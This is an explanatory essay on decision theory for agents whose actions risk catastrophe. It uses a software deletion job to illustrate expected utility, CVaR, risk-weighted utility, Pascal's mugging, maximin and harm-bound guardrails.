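# How an agent should act and gather information when an action might be catastrophic

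## Setting up the decision: act, decline, look first or ask

Decision theory studies how an agent, which may be a person, a public body or a computer program, should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. The choice is particularly hard when an action will very probably bring a modest gain but carries a small chance of irreparable harm. Doctors face this problem with drugs that help most patients and kill a few, and regulators face it with new chemicals. It now also arises in software, because people let language models run commands on real computers.

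An agent in this position can act, decline, look for evidence before deciding, or ask a mentor. Declining means taking a known safe fallback instead of the risky action. A mentor is a trusted person or policy that supplies the right action or takes over. Machine learning papers often use "abstain" for several of these options. For example, *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether language-model agents know when not to act, counts refusing, asking for clarification and withholding a critical action as abstention. It helps to distinguish these options because their drawbacks differ in size and the agent learns nothing from some of them.

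### The deletion job

Suppose a software agent is told to run a deletion job on a server. The server is probably a disposable test copy, but with probability 0.002 it is the live server, which holds customer records. Wiping a test copy has a payoff of 1, wiping the live server has a payoff of -1,000, and declining has a payoff of 0. Checking which server it is reduces the payoff by 0.05.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* breaks such a problem into acts, states and outcomes. Acts are what the agent can do. States are facts outside the agent's control that affect how an act turns out. Here, the state is whether the server is live. An outcome is what an act leads to in a given state, and its utility is a number for how good that outcome is.

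| | Test copy (0.998) | Live server (0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the job | +1 | −1,000 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |
| Check, then run | +0.95 | −1,000.05 |
| Check, then decline | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes that act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

For running the job without a check, that gives

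EU(run) = 0.998 × 1 + 0.002 × (−1,000) = −1.002

against 0 for declining. The standard rule picks the act with the highest expected utility, so the agent should not simply run the job, even though it is 99.8% sure the job is harmless. Other rules give bad outcomes extra weight, but this verdict does not need them.

The decision depends on the sizes of the utilities, not just their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If carrying the umbrella scores 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry with free hands 10, taking the umbrella wins by 5 to 4. If the same outcomes score 4, 2 and 8, their order is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella at home wins by 4.4 to 4. So whoever sets up the deletion problem has to specify how much worse wiping a live server is than the other outcomes. Adding a constant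 to every utility doesn't change which option wins, so declining can be scored at 0 for convenience.

How sure would the agent have to be before running the job made sense? Write p for the probability of harm, g for the gain and L for the loss. Running has expected utility (1 − p)g − pL, which equals zero when g = p(g + L). The break-even probability is therefore

p* = g / (g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 1,000, it is 1/1,001, or just under 0.001. The agent's 0.002 is about twice that.

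In the 1970s, Pauker and Kassirer did the same calculation for medicine, working out when a doctor should treat a patient who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives their threshold as a probability of disease of 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the deletion formula restated as how likely acting must be to be right. With B = 1 and H = 1,000, the agent must be 99.9% sure that it is deleting a test copy. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting one fact twice, once in the probability and again in the utilities. An owner who has already lowered L because the live server has backups should not also lower p for that reason.

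That threshold assumes the doctor has no further test to order. When a test is available, *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes three responses: do nothing if disease is unlikely enough, treat at once if it is likely enough, and investigate in the range between. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, built a similar rule into LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook. LookOut estimated the probability that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting, and used it to decide whether to do nothing, ask, or open the calendar. The width of the middle range depends on how valuable the test result or the user's answer would be.

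### Updating on evidence

The 0.002 is a prior, the probability the agent gives to "live" before it sees some piece of evidence. The probability afterwards is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, for a hypothesis h and evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Suppose the agent notices, without any extra effort, that the server's name contains the word "test". 95% of test copies have such a name, and so do 10% of live servers, because somebody promoted a test machine and never renamed it. Seeing the name lowers the probability that the server is live from 0.002 to (0.10 × 0.002) / (0.10 × 0.002 + 0.95 × 0.998), or about 0.00021. This is well under the break-even point, and running the job now has an expected utility of about +0.79. If the name had lacked the word, the probability would have risen to about 0.035, and running the job would have looked far worse than it did before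 the agent saw the name.

### Chance and ignorance

Evidence helps here because the server is already either a test copy or the live machine, and the agent doesn't know which. Suppose instead that the server is certainly a test copy, but the script has a fault that spreads to the live machine at random, one time in five hundred. The probabilities and utilities are the same, so the expected utility is still −1.002. But now there is nothing to look up, and checking the server's identity would only lower utility by 0.05.

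Engineers call uncertainty from randomness aleatory (or aleatoric) and uncertainty from ignorance epistemic. The line between them is not always firm. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can turn apparent noise into something the modeller could find out. For example, the random fault in the script might be a timing error that a more detailed log would predict. Both kinds can also be present at once. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of the wind load on a building. The wind is random, and engineers also don't know its statistics exactly because they estimate them from limited records.

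Even when uncertainty comes from ignorance, only relevant evidence reduces it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a small construction. A hidden coin flip sets every label in one region of the data, while each label in a second region is a separate coin flip. Any amount of data from the second region leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the first, but a single observation from the first region removes it. Similarly, ten thousand logs from machines already known to be test copies may give the deletion agent no information about this machine, while one look at its incoming traffic could show whether it is a test copy too. Young also proves that disagreement among separately trained networks, a common measure of ignorance, can fall to zero while the ignorance is unchanged, so agreement among an agent's models is a weak reason to skip the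 check.

### What makes a loss a catastrophe

A catastrophe is a loss that no later success can make up for. The loss may be too large for the agent to recover in the time it has. A thousand successful deletions could offset the loss of 1,000, but an agent that will only ever run a few hundred jobs can't complete that many. The loss may also end the agent's chance to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe both forms: rewards with no lower limit, and "trap" states with low rewards and no exit.

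One can sometimes treat a trap as a large loss. If the owner would permanently revoke the agent's access for wiping a live server, and the agent would otherwise have done 5,000 more jobs worth 1 each, those lost jobs bring the total loss to 6,000. The break-even probability then drops to 1/6,001. This calculation requires an estimate of the future value lost to the trap, which an agent still learning about its surroundings may not have.

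*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) gives separate advice for irreversible harms and catastrophic ones. Regulators should pay to keep open the option of preventing a harm later when it is irreversible and they know little about its size or likelihood. They should take special care to guard against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. Irreversibility alone would be too loose a test for catastrophe, because time runs one way and any loss is therefore in a sense irreversible, as Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility*.

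Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* compares three other definitions from philosophers and economists without settling on one. Martin Peterson calls an outcome catastrophic when its utility is at or below a set threshold. But then 155 deaths in one train crash may qualify while the same number spread over a hundred road accidents may not, depending on whether the road deaths count as a single outcome. Keeney compares risks with equal expected deaths and calls the one with the smaller chance of a larger toll more catastrophic, which requires exact probabilities that people often lack. Posner requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with everything before it. Expected utility theory doesn't separate catastrophes from other outcomes, since it multiplies every outcome's utility by its probability. The definition by irreparability is also incomplete, because it leaves open the period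 over which later successes may count.

### How small risks add up

Most agents act more than once. If each action carries a probability p of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5% over 100 actions, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000. Keeping that chance to 1% over 1,000 actions requires a p of about one in 100,000. The deletion agent's break-even point is almost exactly 0.001, so an agent that takes 1,000 jobs whose expected utility is close to break-even has a 63% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

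The p in the formula has to be the chance that each action causes a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models the problem this way. Each round has a probability of avoiding catastrophe, conditional on none so far, and the product of those probabilities is the chance of getting through all the rounds, even if the rounds aren't independent. The formula fits a thousand different servers if each is live with probability 0.001 whatever the others turned out to be. It doesn't fit a thousand runs on one server, because if the first run did no damage, the server was a test copy and the other 999 runs are safe.

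This counts against the practice of ignoring any risk below some small cutoff. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how to decide should not include such cutoffs. Stefánsson gives the example of a regulator who approves each chemical in a set because its individual risk is trivial, and so ignores a substantial risk from the whole set.

### Repeated choices: bandits and regret

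A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards, where the agent sees only the reward of the option it chose. In the version that Liaw and Plaut study, the agent sees an input each round and either commits, which gives a reward of at most 1 with no lower limit, or abstains, which gives a reward of 0. An agent that abstains doesn't learn what reward it would have received by committing, so one that declines every deletion job without checking never learns how many of the servers were live.

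Regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best policy, or a named comparison policy, would have earned. With 999 test copies and one live server, the best policy wipes only the test copies and earns 999. An agent that always declines earns 0, so its regret is 999. An agent that always runs the job earns 999 − 1,000 = −1, so its regret is 1,000. The timid agent and the reckless one therefore have almost the same regret. The usual goal is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that average regret per round goes to zero. Researchers call an algorithm that guarantees this "no-regret", although its total regret may keep rising. That guarantee is too weak when one mistake is final, so Plaut and colleagues require the total gap between the mentor's and the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

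An agent's measured performance also depends on what it is compared with. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts the agent and the mentor in the same state, and each then faces the consequences of its own actions. Some other definitions evaluate the reference policy from whatever states the agent has reached. Under those definitions, an agent that has locked itself out of every useful system counts as performing perfectly from then on, because no policy could do better from there.

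### When declining is not safe

Much of this depends on the 0 in the row for declining. Liaw and Plaut assume that value, but in a real decision someone has to check it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strong form of "better safe than sorry" forbids everything, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk. He attributes part of the rule's appeal to loss aversion, since people mind a loss from change more than a benefit they miss by not changing.

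Suppose the server, live or not, shares a nearly full disk with a payment system, and leaving the disk alone will cause a loss of c. Declining now scores −c, so running the job is better whenever p is below (g + c)/(g + L). With c = 50, the break-even probability rises to 51/1,001, about 5%, and the agent, whose p is 0.002, should run the job. At that p, running the job is better for any c above 1.002. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes the same shift in medicine, noting that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the threshold for treating changes with the patient's condition.

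The fallback can also fail if it comes too late. An agent sees only part of its environment, and *AgentAbstain* points out that the reason to stop may appear only after the agent has started using its tools, when a critical action may already be irreversible. Stopping a deletion halfway can leave a server in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Looking first can also take too long, since the disk may fill up before the evidence arrives. When postponing would do too much harm, Stefánsson suggests considering an alternative flexible enough to leave the best choice open for later. The deletion agent might move the files to cheap storage for a week. This frees the disk, and if the server turns out to be live, the owner has an outage but keeps the records.

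## Choosing a rule for weighing a small chance of disaster

Often no flexible alternative exists, and the agent has to decide how heavily a small chance of disaster should count. Suppose the deletion agent has looked at the server's name and traffic and now gives probability 0.0005 to the server being live. That is half the break-even point, so

EU(run) = 0.9995 × 1 + 0.0005 × (−1,000) = +0.4995

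and an agent that maximises expected utility runs the job. Plenty of people would still hesitate. Economists, engineers and philosophers have proposed several rules that make room for this hesitation, all of which assume that the agent knows the probabilities. The rules disagree about this job.

### Caution through the utility scale

Economists usually explain caution within the expected utility rule by supposing that an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has more money. Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* gives the example of Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. She would rather have $50 than a coin flip for $0 or $100. Her utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An agent with a concave utility function never prefers a gamble to its average payoff for certain.

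The payoffs of the deletion job are utilities, so the −1,000 already includes any caution of this kind. Suppose instead that they are thousands of dollars, and that the owner's utility is the logarithm of total wealth. An owner with $1.1 million should then decline the job, because the bad outcome would leave only $100,000, but an owner with $10 million should run it. Concave utility therefore makes an agent more cautious the closer a loss would bring it to ruin, which seems right.

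The main objection comes from the economist Matthew Rabin, whose results Buchak reports. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth. If concave utility is the reason, that person must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. This is because the utility curve has to bend noticeably within a couple of hundred dollars to explain the first refusal, and the bending compounds over larger ranges. Almost nobody would refuse the second flip whatever the prize, so concave utility can't be the whole reason people avoid small gambles. The objection has less force for someone designing a software agent, who can choose a gentler curve.

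### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average outcome within a stated worst fraction of cases. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, define it for a payoff Z and a tail fraction α as

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_β(Z) dβ

where VaR_β, the value at risk, is the smallest payoff z such that the chance of getting z or less is at least β. For the deletion job with α = 1%, the worst cases consist of the 0.05% in which the agent wipes the live server and another 0.95% in which all goes well:

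CVaR(run) = (0.0005 × (−1,000) + 0.0095 × 1) / 0.01 = −49.05

Declining scores 0, so the agent declines. Equivalently, CVaR is the lowest expected value that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if each can be multiplied by at most 1/α and they must still sum to 1. With α = 1%, the 0.0005 probability can rise a hundredfold to 0.05, which makes the expected value −49.05. The break-even probability falls by the same factor, to about one in 100,000.

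The choice of 1% matters little here. CVaR is negative for every tail fraction up to about one half, because the gain from the good outcome is so small compared with the loss from the bad one.

CVaR became popular in finance as a replacement for using value at risk alone. The deletion job's value at risk at the 1% level is +1, because the agent is more than 99% sure of getting at least that much, and it would still be +1 if wiping the live server meant losing a million. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, recommend CVaR partly because it measures losses beyond the value at risk. CVaR's weakness is that it ignores everything outside the tail. An agent using CVaR at 1% would turn down a job with a 2% chance of losing 1 and a 98% chance of gaining a million, because the job's CVaR is −1.

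Some people do seem to weigh bad outcomes in roughly this way. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a two-stage game. A model using CVaR fitted about 40% of them better than a model using averages, after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the rewards were small, and the model's spread of outcomes represented uncertainty about the reward rates, so the result may be only weak evidence of how people treat real disasters.

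### A cap on the probability of disaster

Another rule forbids any action whose probability of catastrophe is above a fixed limit, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility from the rest. This rule is attractive because nobody has to quantify how bad the catastrophe would be. With a limit of 0.001 per action, the agent is allowed to run the job, and it does so.

But over 1,000 such jobs on separate servers, the probability of at least one disaster is

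1 − 0.9995^1,000 ≈ 39%

An agent that maximises expected utility with these numbers would also accept all 1,000 jobs, but it would take the possible damage into account. The expected total is still +499.5 after subtracting the expected damage. An owner who sets a cap of 0.001 on each job may well believe that the total risk is about 0.001. The owner could instead apply the cap to the whole run, which leaves roughly one in a million for each job, but then someone has to know how many jobs are coming and decide how to divide the permitted risk among them.

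A cap also ignores the size of the possible loss or benefit. It treats a loss of 1,000 and a loss of a million the same if both count as catastrophes, and it forbids a job with a risk of 0.0011 no matter how much good the job would do.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak contrasts Alice with Bob, who gets as much out of the second $50 as the first but would still take a sure $50 over the coin flip. He cares about how the possible outcomes are spread, and in particular about the worst of them. Expected utility theory has to describe him with the same sort of concave curve as Alice, which misstates his reasons. Buchak gives him a separate risk function r. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one,

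REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r is convex, as with r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. A coin flip between $0 and $100 is then worth $25 to someone like Bob, who values money linearly. For the deletion job,

REU(run) = −1,000 + 0.9995² × 1,001 ≈ −0.00075

so the agent declines, but only just. For a small probability of harm q, (1 − q)² is close to 1 − 2q, so squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare disaster and halves the break-even point. This is a far milder form of caution than CVaR at 1%.

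With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and works upwards, adding each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The gamble in Buchak's example pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = $1.375, compared with an average of $2. CVaR follows the same procedure with a risk function that is zero up to 1 − α and then rises linearly to 1. When α = 1%, r(0.9995) = 0.95, which again gives −49.05.

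| Rule | Score for running the job | Choice | Break-even probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | +0.4995 | Run | 0.001 |
| Cap of 0.001 per action | +0.4995, within the cap | Run | 0.001 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | −0.00075 | Decline | 0.0005 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −49.05 | Decline | 0.00001 |

Buchak's best evidence that people reason like Bob is a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No assignment of utilities makes both choices maximise expected utility. Both are consistent with r(p) = p² if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the person as $1 million.

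Choosing r is the awkward part of the theory. Making r very slightly less convex would reverse the deletion agent's decision, and no fact about servers could show which version is correct. Buchak accepts this and holds that r is up to the agent, just as utilities are.

### Plans that the agent abandons

CVaR has another problem when a decision has several stages. Gagne and Dayan give an example with a tail fraction of 10%. An agent has a 90% chance of winning 2, and otherwise reaches a second stage, where it can take a safe 0 or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

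At the start, a plan to gamble has a 1% chance of yielding −2 and a 9% chance of yielding 1, so its worst tenth of outcomes averages 0.7. The worst tenth under a plan to play safe averages 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second choice, the worst tenth of the gamble's remaining outcomes consists only of the −2, so it plays safe. The agent switches because the gain of 1 made up most of the worst tenth at the start but none of it at the second choice.

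An agent like this can lose money whatever happens. Suppose it starts with the safe plan and pays 0.1 to switch to the gambling plan, which raises its CVaR from 0 to 0.6. If it reaches the second choice, it pays another 0.1 to switch back, which leaves it 0.2 worse off than if it had never traded. If it wins at the first stage, it is 0.1 worse off. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Equal Risk Pricing and Hedging* (2021) describes an option seller that plans its hedging with CVaR, fails to follow the plan, and underestimates the capital it needs by 6%.

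One remedy is to judge everything from the starting point and stick to the plan. The agent then has to change its tail fraction as events unfold. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the fraction rises from 10% to 100% at the second choice, so the agent maximises the average from there. According to *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), such a sequence of fractions exists under technical conditions but is hard to derive. The remedy also makes the agent bolder after bad luck, which is worrying when the outcome could be catastrophic. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent crossing a grid above a lava pit. After slipping to the edge of the pit, the agent that stuck to its plan kept heading for its goal, whereas an agent that started at the edge with the same initial tail fraction would have turned back.

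The other remedy is to apply CVaR at each stage to the next stage's CVaR. This nested version is consistent over time, but its caution compounds from stage to stage. In a variant of the same example, the nested agent accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 whose probability is only one in a thousand, even when judged from the second stage. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, show how this happens when each step carries a fixed chance of death and a reward comes at the end. The nested agent plans as if that chance were 1/α times as large. With α = 1%, it treats a risk of 0.05% per step as 5%, and its chance of surviving 100 steps as 0.6% instead of the true 95%.

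Software that learns from experience also has these problems. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports Lim and Malik's finding that a popular family of learning methods produces policies that are optimal neither for CVaR judged from the start nor for the nested version. Most other methods consider only policies that depend on the current situation, but the best action can also depend on what the agent has already won or lost. One proposed fix was to train a single policy that tracks its current tail fraction and works for every starting value. Godbout and Durand prove that in some problems no such policy can be optimal for every starting value. They advise training a separate policy for each level of caution, so an owner would have to choose a tail fraction before training.

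### Is it irrational to depart from expected utility?

The classic argument for expected utility comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the theory for known probabilities in the 1940s. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out four conditions on an agent's preferences that together are enough for the theory:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
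- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing each with the same chance of some C leaves the order unchanged.

An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, so anyone who rejects expected utility must reject at least one of them. CVaR and Buchak's theory both violate independence, as do the usual choices in Allais's puzzle.

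The usual defence of the conditions is that an agent that breaks one of them can be led through a series of trades to a certain loss, like the CVaR agent that paid twice to end up where it began. Bales finds that such arguments exist for completeness, transitivity and independence, but that nobody has produced one for continuity. The closest argument involves an agent that won't accept any risk of C, however small. It will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, a penny to remove a 0.01% risk, and so on without end. This looks odd, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent removes some risk with each penny.

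The CVaR agent in that example loses money only because it trades without looking ahead. If it foresaw its change of mind at the second choice, it would refuse the first trade and avoid this loss. It would still be inconsistent, because it would have to give up a plan that it prefers.

Buchak replies that an agent can't determine its choice just by judging how much it values each outcome and how likely each act is to produce it. It must also decide how much of a secure minimum to give up for a chance of something better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to answer that question the same way. As Ahmed notes in his review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she agrees that maximising expected utility is rational and denies only that it is required.

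Another common defence of expected utility is that it does better in the long run. This is a good argument for an agent that faces thousands of small, unrelated gambles, but a weak one when a gamble could be catastrophic, because an agent that loses its ability to act has no later gambles to make up the loss. The trading argument doesn't depend on a long run, and Buchak's agents have other problems too, such as sometimes turning down free evidence.

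Stefánsson notes that, by the continuity axiom of expected utility, some probability of human extinction is small enough to accept for a 0.1% rise in global GDP. Many people find that hard to accept, but Stefánsson points out that we risk death when we cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill. Expected utility also gives equal value to cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 1% to zero and from 51% to 50%. Under Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², the first cut is worth about twice as much. Someone who thinks removing a risk entirely has special value therefore has a reason to prefer Buchak's rule.

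### Losses with no known limit

So far the loss has been a known number. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examines what happens to expected utility when nobody knows how bad things might get. Its "dismal theorem" concerns how much people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the distant future. That amount depends on the expected marginal utility of future consumption, which is how much one more unit would matter, averaged over all possible futures.

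Let C be future consumption relative to today's, and let Y = ln C. With the utility function Weitzman uses, marginal utility is C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η measures risk aversion, so it grows exponentially as Y falls. If Y has a normal distribution with a known spread, very low values are so improbable that average marginal utility is finite. But if people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, Bayes' rule gives Y a Student-t distribution in Weitzman's model. This looks almost the same in the middle but has "fat" tails, where probabilities fall only as a power of the distance from the centre. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so average marginal utility is infinite.

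More data don't remove the problem, because disasters are by definition rare in the record. Weitzman makes the answer finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation's end. If η = 2 and that amount is 100 times annual consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption; at 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. His theorem is that, for any fixed amount of data, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the amount people would pay does.

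John Broome, whom Stefánsson cites, doubts that losses can be unlimited, since humanity is a finite species on a finite planet. Weitzman's paper has a good answer, which is that any limit removes the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on a limit that nobody knows how to set. He therefore concludes only that a cost-benefit analysis of an open-ended catastrophe may rest mainly on assumptions about the tail, and that speculative probabilities are a reason to keep the tail in the analysis rather than cut it off. He calls this a "generalized precautionary principle". The principle doesn't determine which policy to choose, and if every policy left an unlimited loss possible, expected utility might fail to rank them.

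The theorem does not apply when people know that the damage is limited. For example, the owner of the deletion agent can put an upper limit on the damage from losing the customer records. The theorem becomes relevant if the agent's mistake could spread to systems that nobody has listed.

### Pascal's mugging

Large losses cause problems for expected utility even when they are finite. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* summarises a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You think he is almost certainly lying, so you give his threat a probability of 10^−20. But if he names 10^30 victims, the expected number of deaths from refusing is ten billion. Unlike Pascal's wager, which argues that even a slim chance of infinite reward makes it worth believing in God, this case involves only finite quantities.

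One reply is that bigger threats are less believable. Pascal says something like this in Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), where he rates the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than a smaller sum. But this only helps if the probability falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, and a mugger can easily name a larger number. Another reply is that refusing might, with an equally tiny probability, save just as many people, so that the two possibilities cancel. In his original post, *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky answers this by imagining an AI that calculates such probabilities instead of dismissing them. Unless they cancel exactly, the tiny differences between them would dominate everything the AI does.

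Philosophers call a rule fanatical if a small enough chance of something enormous can outweigh any certain good. Fanaticism is surprisingly hard to avoid. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) argue that every theory has one of three unpleasant features. Imagine starting with a sure gain and moving through a series of gambles, each with 0.999 times the previous chance of winning and a vastly larger prize. After 50,000 steps, the chance of winning is about 2 in 10^22. If every step is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the sure gain. They call a theory with this result reckless. If some step is not an improvement however large the prize, the theory is timid, because it turns down arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid must deny that "better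 than" is transitive.

Bounding the utility function is a form of timidity. With a floor of −1,000,000, the mugger's threat contributes an expected loss of at most 10^−14 at the probability above, so you keep your five dollars. But losses near the floor all get nearly the same score, so a bounded agent is least sensitive to extra harm in the worst catastrophes, where most people would want it to be careful. If the floor were −1,000, the deletion agent would run its job at a probability of 0.0005 even if the live server also held a hospital's records, because the extra harm couldn't lower the score.

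Ignoring tiny probabilities creates different problems. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online essay, looks for a principled cutoff, on the grounds that some probabilities violate an implicit assumption behind expected utility theory, but acknowledges that some arbitrariness remains. With any cutoff, a risk just below it is ignored, however large the loss, while one just above it counts in full. The result can also depend on how finely the outcomes are divided. If the cutoff were 0.0001, a single risk of 0.0005 would count, but the same risk split into ten risks of 0.00005, one for each region's customer records, would not. Ignored risks also add up over many actions, as Stefánsson's example of the regulator and the chemicals showed.

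None of this gives the deletion agent a reason to ignore its own risk of 0.0005, or one in two thousand. A cutoff for ignoring threats like the mugger's could be set far lower, at one in a trillion. Risks of one in two thousand are common in medicine and engineering, and people can often check such estimates against records, which nobody can do for the mugger's threat.

### Avoiding the worst case

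The most cautious rule is maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. CVaR becomes maximin in the limit as the tail fraction shrinks to zero, and Buchak's theory becomes maximin if r(p) is 0 for every p below 1. Under maximin, the deletion agent declines at a probability of 0.0005 and would still decline at one in a trillion.

The precautionary principle is related to this rule but looser. Stefánsson finds no real consensus on what it means, but people generally take it to call for special precaution when the science is uncertain and an action could end in catastrophe. One version is Sunstein's advice to guard against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. The case for this advice is strongest when precaution sacrifices little compared with the possible loss and nobody can estimate the probabilities well. For example, an agent that gives up a gain of 1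 to avoid an unknown chance of losing everything will have little to regret.

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the principle forbids inaction too, and a similar objection applies to maximin. In the nearly full disk example, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that leaving the disk alone will bring down the payment system, at a loss of 2,000, and that running the job would prevent this by freeing the disk. The worst outcome of declining is then −2,000 and the worst outcome of running the job is −1,000, so maximin requires running it. This holds even if the agent is 90% sure that the server is live, in which case running the job has an expected utility of −899.9 and declining has one of −0.002.

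A defender can fairly answer that precaution is meant for cases where nobody has figures like "one in a million" or "90%", but must then give up the worst-case rule wherever the agent has probabilities it can trust. If the agent has only a range of plausible probabilities, it can apply maximin to expected utilities across that range, which at least keeps a one-in-a-million risk from counting as much as a near certainty.

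## Bounding the chance of harm when the right model is unknown

A range of plausible probabilities often comes from rival theories of what is going on. Suppose the deletion agent gets a job on a server with good backups, so that wiping live data would cost 100 instead of 1,000. The break-even probability of harm is then 1/101, or just under 0.01. The agent has three theories about the server:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
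|---|---|---|
| It is a retired test copy | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| It is a test copy that shares some storage with the live server | 0.08 | 0.001 |
| It takes over from the live server at busy times | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Weighted by the posteriors, the probability of harm is

0.90 × 0.0001 + 0.08 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.00417

or about 0.0042. This is less than half the break-even point, and running the job has an expected utility of +0.58. But if the third theory is right, the probability of harm is 0.2 and the expected utility is −19.2. The average hides this because 98% of the weight is on theories that make the job nearly harmless.

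Averaging is reasonable when the posteriors are accurate. The third theory will then be right for about one such job in fifty, and over many unrelated jobs an agent that uses the average will earn more than one that always prepares for the worst. But posteriors are often inaccurate, and a small error matters here. If the third theory's posterior should have been 0.05 instead of 0.02, the average would be just above the break-even point. The owner may also want a limit on the risk that holds whichever theory is true.

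### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a limit of this kind, called a harm bound. They consider a case where several theories fit the data equally well and one is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote among the theories could go against the right one, but the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts can't be lower than the right theory's prediction.

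In practice, theories aren't equally plausible, and someone can always invent one in which an action ends in disaster. The method therefore needs to exclude far-fetched theories, and Bengio and colleagues use each theory's posterior probability to do this.

Each theory assigns probabilities to the observations and a probability of harm to any action in any context. A guardrail, a check that runs before each action, blocks the action if the bound on its probability of harm is above a chosen threshold.

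In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from a fixed source, such as log entries picked at random from a large archive. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts and selects the theory with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than the selected theory predicts.

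The proof is short. With enough independent data, the true theory T ends up with the highest posterior. The selected theory S has the largest product, so

P(S | data) × harm(S) ≥ P(T | data) × harm(T)

Since P(T | data) is at least as large as P(S | data), harm(S) must be at least as large as harm(T).

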